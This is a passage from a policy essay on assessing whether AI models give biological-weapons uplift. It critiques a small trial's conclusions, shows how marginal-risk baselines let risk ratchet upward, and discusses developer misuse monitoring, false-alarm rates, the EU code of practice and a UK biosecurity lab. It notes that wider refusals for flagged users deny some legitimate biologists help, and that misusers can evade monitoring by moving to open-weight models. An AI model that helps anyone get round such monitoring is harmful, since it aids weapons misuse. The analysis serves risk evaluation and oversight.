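Reflection AI concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial can't establish this because it had no comparison group working without a model. If people with only the internet would all have scored zero, even the one nonzero score in the Beam group could be uplift. One nonzero score among ten people is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 44%.

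The trial is consistent with the narrower claim that Beam helps no more than Kimi K3, but such a small difference among so few participants is weak evidence for it. Most participants scored zero, which suggests that the task was too hard, or the time too short, for the trial to distinguish between the models.

NIST advises looking closely at high scorers, which makes the results look more worrying. Someone with no scientific education spent five hours with a model that anyone can download and produced a plan that scored 56 points. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, and the plan might well fail in a laboratory. But one success in ten would matter a great deal if it held up in a larger trial. A marginal-risk rating for Beam would not reflect that success, because Kimi K3 is part of the baseline.

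### How small increases add up

Suppose five models follow a first one, and each is 10% riskier than the one before. Each increase looks small, but the last model's risk is 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times the first one's. After ten releases, it would be about 2.6 times as high. Ten releases could happen quickly, since Reflection AI found 12 open models to compare with its own.

Marginal risk is still the right measure of what one release changes. If Reflection AI had withheld Beam, an actor could have downloaded Kimi K3 or another rival model instead, so withholding it would have protected almost nobody. But every developer can make this argument, and each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the total risk can keep rising even if each developer is right about its own release.

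Beam may not be such a step, because it performed worse than the leading open models on most of the tests. The objection is therefore stronger against the rule than against this release.

A developer could fix the rule by also reporting a comparison with a baseline that stays the same, such as people with only the internet or an older model that researchers have studied in a laboratory trial. The developer would also have to set a limit on the total increase over that baseline and say what it would do if a model reached the limit. For an open-weight model, that might mean not publishing the weights, even though the latest increase was small.

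### What monitoring has shown

Developers of closed models can see how people use them, so their records could show whether anyone is trying to get past these barriers. Public evidence on this is scarce. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had repeatedly shut down misuse attempts, including research that could have supported work on biological weapons. The report doesn't say how many attempts there were, how skilled the users were, or whether any intended harm.

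The statement is some evidence that worrying requests occur and that monitoring catches some of them, but it can't provide a rate of attempts for a chain calculation. Research that could support a weapon may also be legitimate science, so an account that Anthropic closed didn't necessarily belong to an attacker.

As with suspicious DNA orders, nearly every flag would be a false alarm. Righetti's baseline for people without a science degree is 0.01 attempts per million people a year. At that rate, about five of 500 million users would make an attempt each year. Monitoring that wrongly flagged one innocent user in 100,000 would flag 5,000 of them. A count of closed accounts would therefore mostly measure how sensitive the monitoring is. Developers could instead publish how many cases human reviewers judged serious, what kinds of barrier those users asked about, and roughly how much training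 they seemed to have, without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users its systems flag as potentially high risk, which lets it act on uncertain flags without closing accounts. This restricts an innocent user less than a ban would, though a biologist flagged by mistake still loses some help with legitimate work.

As open-weight models improve, developers' records will cover a shrinking share of the people who attempt chemical or biological misuse, and a fall in detected attempts could just mean that these people have switched to open-weight models.

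### The EU code and the UK laboratory

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The risks that developers of the most capable models must assess under the code include enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. This risk covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm such actors could achieve.

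This wording covers more than most company thresholds do. It applies to every stage from design to use, so it covers help with acquiring materials or planning a release as well as help in the laboratory. It also includes accidents, which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to take more seriously, and it isn't limited to novices. But the code doesn't quantify "significantly", and developers still propose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

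The code also allows a lighter process for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier reference model. In general, the reference model must either predate the code or have gone through a full assessment with an acceptable result. The second condition helps prevent increases in risk from adding up unnoticed, because a developer can't justify a new model just by comparing it with a rival's model that nobody has assessed.

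In autumn 2026 the UK government set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, which Hindustan Times describes as the first of its kind. The lab is meant to use AI to speed up medical research and to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind will work with the lab on research and plans to give it access to DeepMind's models.

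The lab could supply evidence that developers currently lack when they make decisions. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, so the government's share alone could pay for dozens of laboratory trials, including some with trained scientists and current models. But up to two thirds of the lab's support could come from two companies whose models it might study. The lab would be a more credible check on these companies if it could choose its own tests and publish unwelcome results without their consent.
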